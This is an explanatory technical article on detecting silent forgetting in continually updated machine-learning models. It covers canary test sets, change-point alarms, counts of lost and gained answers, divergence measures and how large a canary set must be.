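# Detecting silent forgetting in continually updated models with canary sets and change-point monitoring

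## What is silent forgetting, and how can a canary set reveal it?

Silent forgetting happens when a machine-learning model loses an ability on an earlier task during an update, and the loss does not show in the measures its developers watch. An update is any further training that replaces one version of a released model with the next, such as when a company trains a language model on new material. If the new version handles that material better but has lost something the old one could do, the update looks like a success until someone needs the lost ability.

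Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of artificial neural networks to lose earlier learning quickly and drastically when they learn something new. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 were the first to demonstrate it. They trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and even a little of the later training drastically damaged the earlier learning. Researchers had at first expected the loss to be mild. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues supposed that the many small changes training makes to a network would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget far less in comparable conditions.

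Forgetting happens because old and new tasks share the same parameters. Training on the new task moves those parameters towards values that reduce its error, and ordinary training has no term that keeps them near the values the old task needs. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so the cause is not a lack of room in the network. Developers can therefore avoid forgetting by retraining from scratch on all the data. In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), Kemker, McClure and colleagues describe this as the common fix, but a slow one with millions or billions of examples. They also compared five kinds of method for avoiding forgetting without full retraining, on images and sounds, and concluded that none had solved the problem.

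Forgetting is silent mostly because developers usually decide whether to ship an update by its score on the new task, which can be almost useless for judging performance on old ones. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to classify the stance a text takes, in four ways that differed in how much old material they mixed in. The gain on the new task was nearly the same each time, between 27.7 and 27.9 percentage points, so a developer could not have told the resulting models apart by that score alone. But on four older tasks that none of the mixtures contained, average accuracy fell by 4.3 points after plain training and rose by 1.1 points after the most protective mixture.

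Live use does not reliably reveal forgetting. Users rarely call on some old abilities, so complaints come late or never, and real requests come without correct answers to measure accuracy against. Averages over many tasks can also hide forgetting. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a model that scores 0% on one task and 100% on another has the same average as a model with those scores reversed. Even within one task, newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones and leave the total unchanged. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that go on learning, warns of the opposite problem, that a system which looks stable may simply have stopped adapting. Old-task retention and new-task learning therefore need separate scores.

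### The table of accuracies

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the field's standard way of keeping them separate. Developers test the model on every task after it finishes each one, and record the results in a table. Each row is a version of the model and each column is a task, so the entry A(t,k) is the accuracy of version t on task k. The table can have more rows than tasks if developers test more often. Testing a model after weekly updates adds 52 rows a year, regardless of the number of tasks.

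Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a small real example in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*. They trained a small add-on to Mistral-7B, an open language model, on three tasks in turn: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews, and extracting facts from notes into JSON, a structured data format. Each task had 64 test items. The entries are percentages of correct answers under plain training, averaged over two runs.

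| Version | News | Sentiment | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, before training | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| 1, after news | 82.0 | 73.4 | 0.0 |
| 2, after sentiment | 50.8 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| 3, after JSON | 55.5 | 78.1 | 98.4 |

The diagonal shows that each update succeeds on its own task, with accuracies of 82.0, 95.3 and 98.4, but the columns show losses on earlier tasks. Accuracy on news ends about 20 points below its level before the model had any news training. The last update lowers accuracy on sentiment by 17 points, yet the average over the tasks learned so far rises from 73.0 to 77.3 because it now includes the new task's high accuracy.

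The usual summary of such a table is the average forgetting of Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. For one earlier task k, it is the best accuracy that any previous version reached, minus the accuracy now:

forgetting(t,k) = max A(s,k) over versions s before t, minus A(t,k)

The average includes every task before the newest. In the table, forgetting is about 27 points on news and 17 on sentiment, so the average is about 22.

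Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure, backward transfer, is the model's current accuracy on a task minus its accuracy just after learning that task, so an improvement is positive. Measuring the loss from the best past accuracy instead can give a different result. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on a task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages. The loss is 0.2 from the starting accuracy but 0.3 from the best, because the larger figure includes the 0.1 that later training first added and then removed.

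Averages over runs need the same caution as averages over tasks. Ma and colleagues' two runs used the same model, recipe and test items but different random seeds. After the sentiment update, one run's news score had fallen from 54 to 49 correct out of 64, while the other's had fallen from 51 to 16. Two runs are too few to estimate how common such a collapse is, but they show that a recipe that did little harm once may do a great deal the next time. This is a reason to test every version and not only the training method. Of the 85 wrong answers the final versions gave on the two old tasks, 83 were valid labels, so almost none were formatting errors.

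Filling in the whole table takes a lot of testing. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026), which applies the best-minus-current measure to the memory of language-model systems, notes that an exact figure requires testing each past task at every intermediate state, and uses an approximation instead. Running a full benchmark for every old task after each weekly update soon becomes impractical.

### The canary set and the monitoring loop

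A canary set is a small labelled test set for one earlier task. Developers keep it out of training and score the model on it again after updates, which makes each column of the table easy to fill in. The word "canary" has other meanings in the field. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a canary is a trial deployment that compares a new version of a model with the old one on a window of live cases. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), canaries are coded strings that researchers plant in training data to measure memorisation. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) uses both "canary" and "forgetting", but there forgetting means that the model's memory of planted examples fades.

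Monitoring with canary sets is a loop that starts before the first update. Developers reserve questions for each ability they want to keep, check that the current model can answer most of them, and store its answers. This model is the reference version. The check is needed because a later wrong answer is evidence of forgetting only if the model could answer the question before. In their own experiments, Ma and colleagues also require that the old behaviour be demonstrated before the new training starts, and that later tests use the same prompts and scoring rules. Otherwise, a change of wording could be mistaken for a change in the model.

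After each update, the developers hold an evaluation round, in which they run the new version on every canary set and record the scores. One low score is seldom conclusive, so a sequential detector accumulates evidence across rounds. The standard example is CUSUM, the cumulative sum detector, which keeps a running total that grows while scores stay low and restarts at zero when the accumulated evidence no longer points to a decline. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a preset threshold.

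A person may then investigate, or an automatic update gate may accept the new version, scale the change down or undo it. The trial deployments in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* end in a gate that restores the old version if the new one's accuracy falls short by more than a fixed margin. The paper acknowledges two weaknesses of this rule, both of which a canary set with a similar gate would inherit. First, repeated checks during the trial cause more needless rollbacks than a single check would. Second, the gate only compares the two versions, so a new version that beats the old one passes even if both have become worse than they should be. If a gate tolerates a loss of two points against last week's version, a model that loses half a point a week will pass every time and be down five points after ten weeks. The detector therefore needs a baseline for "nothing lost" that does not fall along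 with the model's performance.

The loop can also fail at its first step. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a model that trains on tasks it creates, with a gate that approves or rejects each release. If the canary set is empty, the gate skips the canary check. In an earlier revision of the software, releases trained this way reached the gate with no canary tasks; the current revision supplies up to 20. A skipped check and a passed check both let the release through, so someone has to record which one happened.

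Even a full canary set can detect only the changes that its scoring rule measures. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found cases where the answer stayed the same after an update but the evidence behind it shifted, for example from the image to language patterns. One protective method, which trains the new version to imitate the old one's answers, cut the average fall in accuracy from 2.72% to 1.57%. However, 66.3% of the diagnostic slices then showed hidden drift, compared with 14.4% under plain sequential training. The estimates of evidence use are indirect, since they come from suppressing one channel at a time and measuring the rise in error, but they suggest that a model can change while its canary score stays level.

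### A fixed test and a changing model

Engineers already run statistical alarms on deployed models, mostly for a different problem, data drift, in which the model stays fixed and the incoming data changes. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on nine of the ten handwritten digits and then fed it a stream of new images in batches of 20. From the 51st batch on, they could mix in the digit it had never seen. Because a deployed model has no correct answers to check its predictions against, they could not use accuracy. Instead, they tested whether the distribution of the model's confidence in its predictions had changed.

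A canary set keeps the questions fixed while the model changes, which is the reverse of drift monitoring on a stream of new cases. The labels are known, so accuracy can be measured directly, and if prompts and scoring stay the same, any change in the score must come from the model. But the statistics of drift monitoring rely on a fresh sample each time, so that luck in individual batches tends to average out. A canary set repeats the same questions every week, so if they happen to be easier than the task as a whole, they are easier in every round. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will get exactly the same score until it is updated, so any scatter between rounds comes from training. Adding questions will not necessarily reduce that scatter, because it measures each version more precisely but still leaves only one new version a week.

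### A running example

Suppose a canary set has 200 questions for one old task. The developers assume that the model answers 90% of such questions correctly, or 180 out of 200, and they fear a fall to 85%, or 170. They update the model once a week and score it after each update, so they have only one new score a week with which to detect a drop of ten correct answers.

The baseline here is 90%. A false alarm is an alarm when the model has lost nothing. Detection delay is the number of observations between a real loss and the alarm, so with weekly scores, a delay of eight means that an impaired model has been in use for about two months. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases the delay. An alarm at any score below 180 would catch a real loss quickly, but if each week's score were an independent draw at 90% accuracy, it would also go off in roughly 44% of the weeks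 without a loss. A threshold far below 170 would rarely cause a false alarm but might miss the feared loss for months.

Repeating a test makes a false alarm far more likely than it is in a single run. If developers run a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on 52 independent weekly scores, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. Sequential methods therefore use the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For the weekly 5% test, it is 20 weeks. Ackerman and colleagues warn that a run length of 100 may be much too short for a busy data stream, where 5,000 could be more suitable. At one score a week, a run length of 100 means an average of nearly two years before a false alarm on a single canary set, but a developer with a dozen independent sets would get one about every eight weeks.

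These calculations assume that the scores are stationary and independent. Stationarity means that the scores follow one unchanging distribution until a real change occurs. Independence means that, given that distribution, one week's score carries no information about the next week's. A simulation by Ackerman and colleagues shows how much independence matters. They applied a 5% test 81 times to overlapping stretches of the same unchanged data, and the chance of at least one false alarm was about 23%. For 81 independent tests, it would have been 98.4%.

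Weekly canary scores fit both assumptions poorly. Each version is trained from the previous one and tested on the same 200 questions, so if the model happens to start missing a question in March, it may well still miss it in April. Scores can also fall and then recover, as in the stability gap, a sharp drop just after training on a new task begins. The 90% is also an assumption. If the model's real accuracy was 88% from the start, every round adds a little false evidence of a loss.

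## What should be measured on each canary question?

For each canary question, developers can record whether the new and reference versions answered correctly, how much probability the new version gives to the right answer, and how far its distribution over possible answers has moved from the reference version's. These records support four measures: average accuracy, counts of correct answers lost and gained, the loss or margin on the right answer, and the divergence between the two versions' outputs. A good measure detects small changes and the kind that matters to users. Right answers becoming wrong matters to users, so developers should record whether each answer is right or wrong for every question under every version. Probabilities can give an earlier but less direct warning.

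### Lost and gained items

A lost item is a canary question that the model answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it, and a gained item is the reverse. If an update to the running example's model loses 10 items and gains 10, the score stays at 180 out of 200. But the gains don't help someone who relied on one of the lost answers.

Exchanges on this scale are common between real releases. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of open language models on the same questions. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro fell by only 0.6 points, but the new version missed 277 of the 951 questions that the old one had answered correctly. It must also have correctly answered roughly 260 that the old one had missed. Between two versions of Mistral 7B, accuracy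 on a set of mathematics problems rose by 1.8 points, while 248 of 449 correct answers became wrong. These releases were months apart, so a weekly update would probably cause far fewer exchanges.

The idea comes from software testing, where a regression is a feature that worked until an update broke it. Sheng and Lu report that Yan and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in 2021, in work on training new versions to keep the old one's right answers. Xie and colleagues brought it to language models the same year. In this literature, a lost item is a "negative flip", and the negative flip rate is the share of previously right answers that the new version gets wrong. Other authors divide by all the questions, which gives a much smaller figure. For example, 277 lost items are 29% of Llama 3's right answers but 9% of the 3,000 test questions.

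McNemar's test shows whether losses outnumber gains by more than luck would explain. It ignores every question whose result stayed the same. If an update is as likely to turn a wrong answer right as the reverse, each changed item is a coin toss. Suppose the canary set shows 10 lost items and 2 gained, so that accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The one-sided p-value is the chance of at least 10 losses in 12 tosses:

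p = (66 + 12 + 1) / 2^12 = 79 / 4,096 ≈ 0.019

The three numbers in the bracket are how many ways there are to get 10, 11 and 12 losses. A standard test that treats 180 out of 200 and 172 out of 200 as scores on different sets of questions gives a p-value of about 0.11. Pairing the answers makes the test more sensitive because a hard question is equally hard for both versions.

The p-value depends on the total number of items that change as well as on the net loss. A fall from 180 to 170 correct answers gives a p-value of 0.001 if the update loses 10 items and gains none, 0.021 if it loses 15 and gains 5, and 0.049 if it loses 20 and gains 10. With 10 lost and 10 gained, the test correctly finds no sign of a net decline, but users who need one of the lost answers are still worse off. Developers therefore need to look at the lost items as well as the p-value.

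The test also assumes that items change independently, but a single formatting fault can make dozens of answers wrong at once. If developers keep only questions that the reference version answered correctly, the test can't detect any gains, and any random variation in the answers will look like a loss.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice question, a lost item may be a lucky guess that was not repeated. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, proposed a correction that needs only the accuracy before and after training and the number of options, k. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Since wrong guesses outnumber lucky ones by k − 1 to 1, a model with accuracy a has lucky guesses on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. Their second assumption is that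 guesses before and after training are independent. The expected share of items lost by chance is then:

chance losses = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract the share of items lost by chance from the observed share of lost items and set any negative result to zero. They subtract the same amount from the share of gained items, because chance gains equal chance losses.

In their example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of items are lost. They put the corrected figure at about 6%, but the formula as printed gives 8%, because it subtracts chance losses of 0.20/3 × 0.30, or 2%, from the 10%.

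The last factor, the new version's error rate over all questions, seems to be a larger problem. If the model got a four-option question right by guessing and still has to guess after the update, it will miss the question 75% of the time, whatever its average error rate. Suppose the 200 canary questions have four options and an update changes nothing that the model has learned. At 90% accuracy, the model has learned about 173 answers and guesses the other 27, getting about 7 right. If it makes new random guesses after the update, about 5 of those 7 will turn wrong, and about 5 of the 20 wrong answers will turn right. The correction removes less than one item from each count, so it would still leave more than four items counted as lost when none were.

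Guesses are unlikely to be fully independent. If a model always picks its most probable answer, a small update may leave most of its guesses unchanged. There are then few chance losses to remove, and the correction removes real ones. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, and this randomness makes guesses less likely to repeat. They suspect that Intellect-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, barely differs from the model it was trained from. After correction, it had lost 1.3% of items and gained 1.4%. If all its guesses had been independent and every question had four options, the formula would have left about 3%. The lower figures suggest that many guesses repeat, although the benchmarks vary in their number of options.

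Developers can avoid most of this by writing canary questions with open answers, which a model can seldom guess. They can also ask each question several times and compare how often the two versions of the model answer correctly. Sheng and Lu credit a form of this repeated sampling to Cacioli (2026), who argues that it is more reliable than comparing single answers.

### Losses by kind of training

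Harmon and colleagues used their corrected counts to compare almost 30 combinations of model and training. They tested each model before and after training, using the same questions from 12 public benchmarks. They sorted the questions into nearly 100 subjects, then grouped the subjects into broader categories such as mathematics, logic and culture. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an option. Prompts for models without instruction training also included worked examples to show the answer format.

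The table gives the lowest and highest overall results for each kind of training, as percentages of all questions after the correction. Pretraining is a model's first, general training on large amounts of text, and a base model has had only this training. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests.

| Kind of training | Lost items | Gained items |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
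| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Further pretraining on a speciality brought few gains elsewhere, and the model specialised in mathematics lost the most. Between Qwen2.5 and its coding version with 7 billion parameters, the difference in accuracy showed little forgetting, but counting individual questions showed that 7.6% were lost and 6.2% gained.

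Gains in one subject can hide losses in another. After instruction tuning, the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters lost 23.4% of general-knowledge items and gained 5.1%, while on mathematics it lost 6.2% and gained 17.8%. Overall, it lost 8.0% of items and gained 8.9%, so a developer with one mixed canary set would have seen a slight improvement.

Training base models to reason brought large gains in mathematics and logic, usually with modest losses. The exception was a mathematics model that lost 21.4%, mainly because it stopped following the prompt properly. Reasoning training after instruction tuning did little harm when the data set was small. With large data sets, the results ranged from almost no change in Intellect-2 to a loss of 28.8% in a model trained on mathematics problems, and no single factor explained the spread. Harmon and colleagues also found that merging, which blends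 the parameters of the old and new models, did not reliably prevent losses.

The paper concludes that common training pipelines cause far less forgetting than research on continual learning had suggested. The exact levels should be read with some caution, because random sampling and imperfect correction for guessing can both make a model that has forgotten nothing appear to lose items. The differences between subjects are harder to explain that way. Guessing adds equally to losses and gains, so it cannot alone produce the 18-point gap between them on general knowledge. The answer format could still produce that gap, because some of the models trained on code put their answers inside programs, and such a model may have the knowledge but fail to give it in the required form.

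### The probability of the right answer

A right-or-wrong score doesn't change until an answer does. If the probability of the right option falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on 50 canary questions, a model that picks its most probable option still answers all 50 correctly. But the loss on the right answer, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51 on each question. The margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one, and it reaches zero when the answer flips. Both measures can reveal a decline before it affects any user.

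Margins can also change when users will never lose anything. For example, an update that makes a model less certain about everything lowers every margin without changing any answers. Developers also need access to the model's probabilities to calculate margins, and it is often unclear which wording of a long written answer to score as correct.

Some evidence suggests that updates tend to break answers with thin margins. Sheng and Lu measured the gap between a model's two highest-scoring options. On questions the old version answered correctly, this gap is the correct answer's margin. They then tested how well a small gap in the old version predicted which items the update would lose. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lost item ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one, where 0.5 is chance. On MMLU-Pro, the gap's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83 across five updates.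 For mathematics and code, they instead used the old model's average confidence in its written answer, and the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.70 for mathematics and 0.44 to 0.70 for code.

The conformal measure uses a model's probabilities in a more elaborate way, by counting how many of the most probable answers it takes to reach a threshold. Pitsiorlas, Jamoussi and Kountouris (2025), in *A Conformal Predictive Measure for Assessing Catastrophic Forgetting*, set the threshold using labelled examples of old tasks that they held out of training. For each example, they add up the answers' probabilities, starting with the most probable, until they reach the right answer. They choose a threshold high enough to cover most of these totals, typically 90% of them. For each test question, they then list the most probable answers until their combined probability reaches the threshold. The measure is the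 average length of this list over all earlier tasks, and a longer list means a less certain model.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested list length as a measure of forgetting on a small neural network and four sets of images. The network learned five classes first and then five more, one at a time. If the measure worked well, list length would closely follow accuracy on the earlier classes. They call the relationship strong, but the distance correlation, which runs from 0 for no dependence to 1, ranged from 0.18 to 0.80. Under ordinary training it never exceeded 0.60. The higher values came from a training method that protects parameters important to earlier tasks, and even with that method the correlation was below 0.50 on two of the four image sets. Measuring list length also requires labelled examples of every old task, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. List length may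 have some use as a second signal, but these results do not support it as a replacement for accuracy.

### Divergence between two versions

Divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved, regardless of which answer is right. The most common form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old version to the new one:

KL(old, new) = sum over all outputs y of p_old(y) × log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

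The divergence between the old and new versions' output distributions is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as the new version gives less probability to outputs the old one favoured. Developers can compute it on any prompt, even one without a labelled correct answer.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models can predict forgetting, even when it is measured only on the new task. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with dozens of training settings, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning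 left the older abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small experiment they could repeat many times. They trained a simple network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. When they plotted accuracy lost on clothing against KL divergence on the digits, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fell on one curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation. They then fine-tuned the network on correct labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, in the small network at least, the size of the divergence mattered more than the training method. In the language models, the curve accounted for 71% of the variation, and Shenfeld and colleagues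 attribute the rest to noise in their estimates.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, but removing it hardly changed the balance between new learning and forgetting in most cases. This is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues, who also used no such penalty and argue that learning from its own answers keeps a model close to where it began. But a simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that the results depend on how a model's outputs are distributed. When the distribution had a single peak, the equivalent of reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old distribution than the equivalent of supervised fine-tuning (0.70 against 0.64). When old and new tasks had separate peaks,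 the reinforcement learning equivalent left the old peak largely intact, while the supervised equivalent lost 0.12. Sheng and Lu regard the predictive value of KL divergence as unsettled, and cite Chen and colleagues as having found it limited and inconsistent.

Two updates can diverge equally from the old version on a canary set but affect accuracy differently. Suppose the old version gives the right option a probability of 0.40 and two wrong options 0.30 each. One update changes these to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, so the model now picks a wrong option. Another changes them to 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, so the model favors the right option more strongly. The KL divergence is 0.029 in both cases. Divergence tracks accuracy even less closely for longer answers, because a model can reword a whole paragraph without making it wrong, or change one digit and make the answer wrong.

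Real updates show the same effect. On MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu used a symmetric variant of KL divergence to rank questions by how far the answer probabilities had moved. Among questions the old version had answered correctly, the ranking separated those the new version got wrong from those it still got right almost perfectly, with AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. This is nearly true by definition, since a right answer can only become wrong if the probabilities move. Over all the questions, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, because a large movement could also mean that a wrong answer had become right or been replaced by another wrong answer. Divergence therefore detects change much better than it detects loss. Developers can use it to spot an update that has moved the model unusually far, as some automatic gates do, but they still need the correct answers to know whether the update made the model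 worse.

### Can developers predict which questions will break?

If an easily computed signal could identify the questions a model would start getting wrong after an update, developers could watch for it in live requests and rely less on labelled canary sets. Sheng and Lu tested whether such a signal exists. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case. Their six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Every model gave its most probable answer, so no lost item came from random sampling.

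The baseline was the new version's confidence in its own answer. Other signals were tested to see whether they improved on it, including the old version's confidence, how widely the model spread its attention over the prompt, how far its internal representation of the text had moved, and how differently the two versions rated the same written answer.

The best signal depended on the task. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old version had answered correctly. On the harder mathematics set, its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.68. Comparing how the two versions rated the new answer helped there in three of the five updates. This comparison helped most often on programming, where fluent-looking code can still fail its tests. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. The programming results are the least certain because the smaller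 of the two programming sets had only 10 to 17 lost items per update.

These figures also overstate how well the signals would work on live requests, because the test included only questions that the old version answered correctly, and identifying those questions requires labels that live requests lack. Without that restriction, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. A few of the signals that compare versions declined less, such as one on programming that fell only from 0.80 to 0.76, but which signals these were varied with the task and the update.

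Sheng and Lu used a signal that compared the old and new versions to pick the riskiest-looking 10% of questions, and sent those back to the old version. Across three pairs of update and benchmark, this caught between 27% and 31% of the lost answers, while random choice would catch 10%. But it also sent back questions that only the new version could answer, and overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The one clear improvement was on programming, where it recovered five of 17 lost answers.

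## How large must a canary set be, and what should it contain?

To detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85% in one comparison of two versions, developers need about 220 questions if both versions answer the same ones, or about 540 per version if they answer different ones. At these sizes, the comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the drop. Developers need more questions to detect a smaller drop, or if updates change many answers in both directions, or if they monitor many tasks at once. A random sample of questions from the task is a good default. Developers should add separate sets for rare cases that matter and keep some questions that the model gets wrong.

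### How far a score can stray

A score on 200 questions is an estimate of the model's accuracy on all questions of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. If the model's accuracy on the pool is p, and each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging m independent answers divides the variance by m, and the standard error is its square root:

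standard error = √(p(1 − p) / m)

For 90% accuracy and 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.09/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of such sets would give a score within 4.2 points (1.96 standard errors) of the true accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, its score on those 200 questions is exact. The standard error then describes only the uncertainty in using that score to estimate performance on the rest of the task.

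The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results for models of known accuracy. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. It also shrinks to nothing when every answer is right, because p(1 − p) is then zero. That is a real risk for canary sets, which test abilities the model has already mastered. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, where z is 1.96 and p is the observed score:

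(p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m)

The Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100% for 50 right answers out of 50. For 180 out of 200, it runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, compared with 85.8% to 94.2% for the usual interval. The choice of interval makes little difference to the running example, but it matters for sets of a few dozen questions.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose developers want a false alarm in only 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. They must set the alarm line 1.645 standard errors below zero difference. To catch a real fall 80% of the time, the fall must lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond that line. The smallest fall they can reliably catch, δ, is therefore 2.487 standard errors. If V is the variance that one question adds to the difference, the standard error is √(V/m), and solving for m gives:

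m = 2.487² × V / δ² = 6.18 × V / δ²

Miller gives the same formula for a two-sided test, which also looks for improvements and uses 1.96 in place of 1.645.

When the two versions answer separate sets, their variances add up:

V = 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2175

m = 6.18 × 0.2175 / 0.05² ≈ 538 questions per version

On a shared set, each question adds −1 to the difference if it is lost, +1 if it is gained, and 0 otherwise. If the update loses 7% of items and gains 2%, then:

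V = 0.07 + 0.02 − (0.07 − 0.02)² = 0.0875

m = 6.18 × 0.0875 / 0.05² ≈ 217 questions in total

The saving depends on how many answers change. All four rows below describe the same fall from 90% to 85%.

| Items lost | Items gained | Questions needed on a shared set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 118 |
| 7% | 2% | 217 |
| 10% | 5% | 365 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 538 |

The last row assumes that the two versions' answers are independent, so testing both on the same questions brings no benefit. Real updates can come fairly close to this. In Sheng and Lu's study, about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. At that rate, detecting a five-point fall would take about 440 questions. Developers can estimate their own rate by counting the items lost and gained in a few past updates.

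The running example's 200 questions are slightly too few. If the update loses 7% of items and gains 2%, a single comparison of both versions on the same 200 questions has about a 77% chance of detecting the loss. The chance would be only 45% if each version answered a separate set of 200. The exact form of McNemar's test needs slightly more questions than these approximations suggest.

Smaller losses take many more questions to detect, because the sample-size formula divides by δ². If an update loses 4% of items and gains 2%, detecting the two-point fall takes about 920 questions even on a shared set. Miller's own example, which uses a two-sided test to detect a three-point difference, requires 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. A canary set can be smaller if its developers are willing to miss small losses.

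### Groups of questions and repeated answers

The formulas assume that the questions are independent, but a model tends to get questions about the same passage, or translations of one question, right or wrong together. Miller calculated standard errors with and without correcting for such groups, using results from Anthropic's models. The correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and almost doubled it on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it changed the standard error by only 10%.

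If the standard error is three times as large, the set needs nine times as many questions for the same precision. Suppose the 200 canary questions come from 40 passages with five questions each, and the correlation between results on the same passage is 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent questions, so the set is only as informative as 67 independent questions. When developers compare two versions, the relevant correlation is the extent to which questions on the same passage are lost or gained together. Developers with a fixed budget should therefore write one question on each of many passages.

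A model that samples its answers may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which adds another source of variance. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this variance. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would produce the same number of answers but cut it to about 4 points. Repeating questions makes sense when labelled questions are scarce and running the model takes little compute.

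Developers might instead remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. At a temperature of zero, a 60% chance of answering a question correctly becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. In his true-or-false example, where the original chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples the variance between questions. When the model answers in a single token, he prefers to use the probability of the right answer as the score.

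### Why the largest measured drop is too large

In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested what happens when old-task test sets shrink. They trained a small network on the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST data set, two at a time, mixing in stored examples of earlier digits. After every training step, they measured its accuracy on each pair it had learned. For each pair, they recorded the largest drop in accuracy between any two tests within a window of 100 steps, then averaged these drops over the pairs. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, in percentage points.

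| Questions per task | Largest drop within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Full test set | 20.8 ± 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.2 ± 3.7 |
| 100 | 27.8 ± 3.3 |

The drop measured with 1,000 items was close to that on the full test set, but with 100 items it was seven points higher. Two harder image benchmarks showed the same pattern. On one, the measured drop was 77.8 points with the full set and 81.7 with 100 items, and on the other it was 64.2 with the full set and 71.6 with 100 items.

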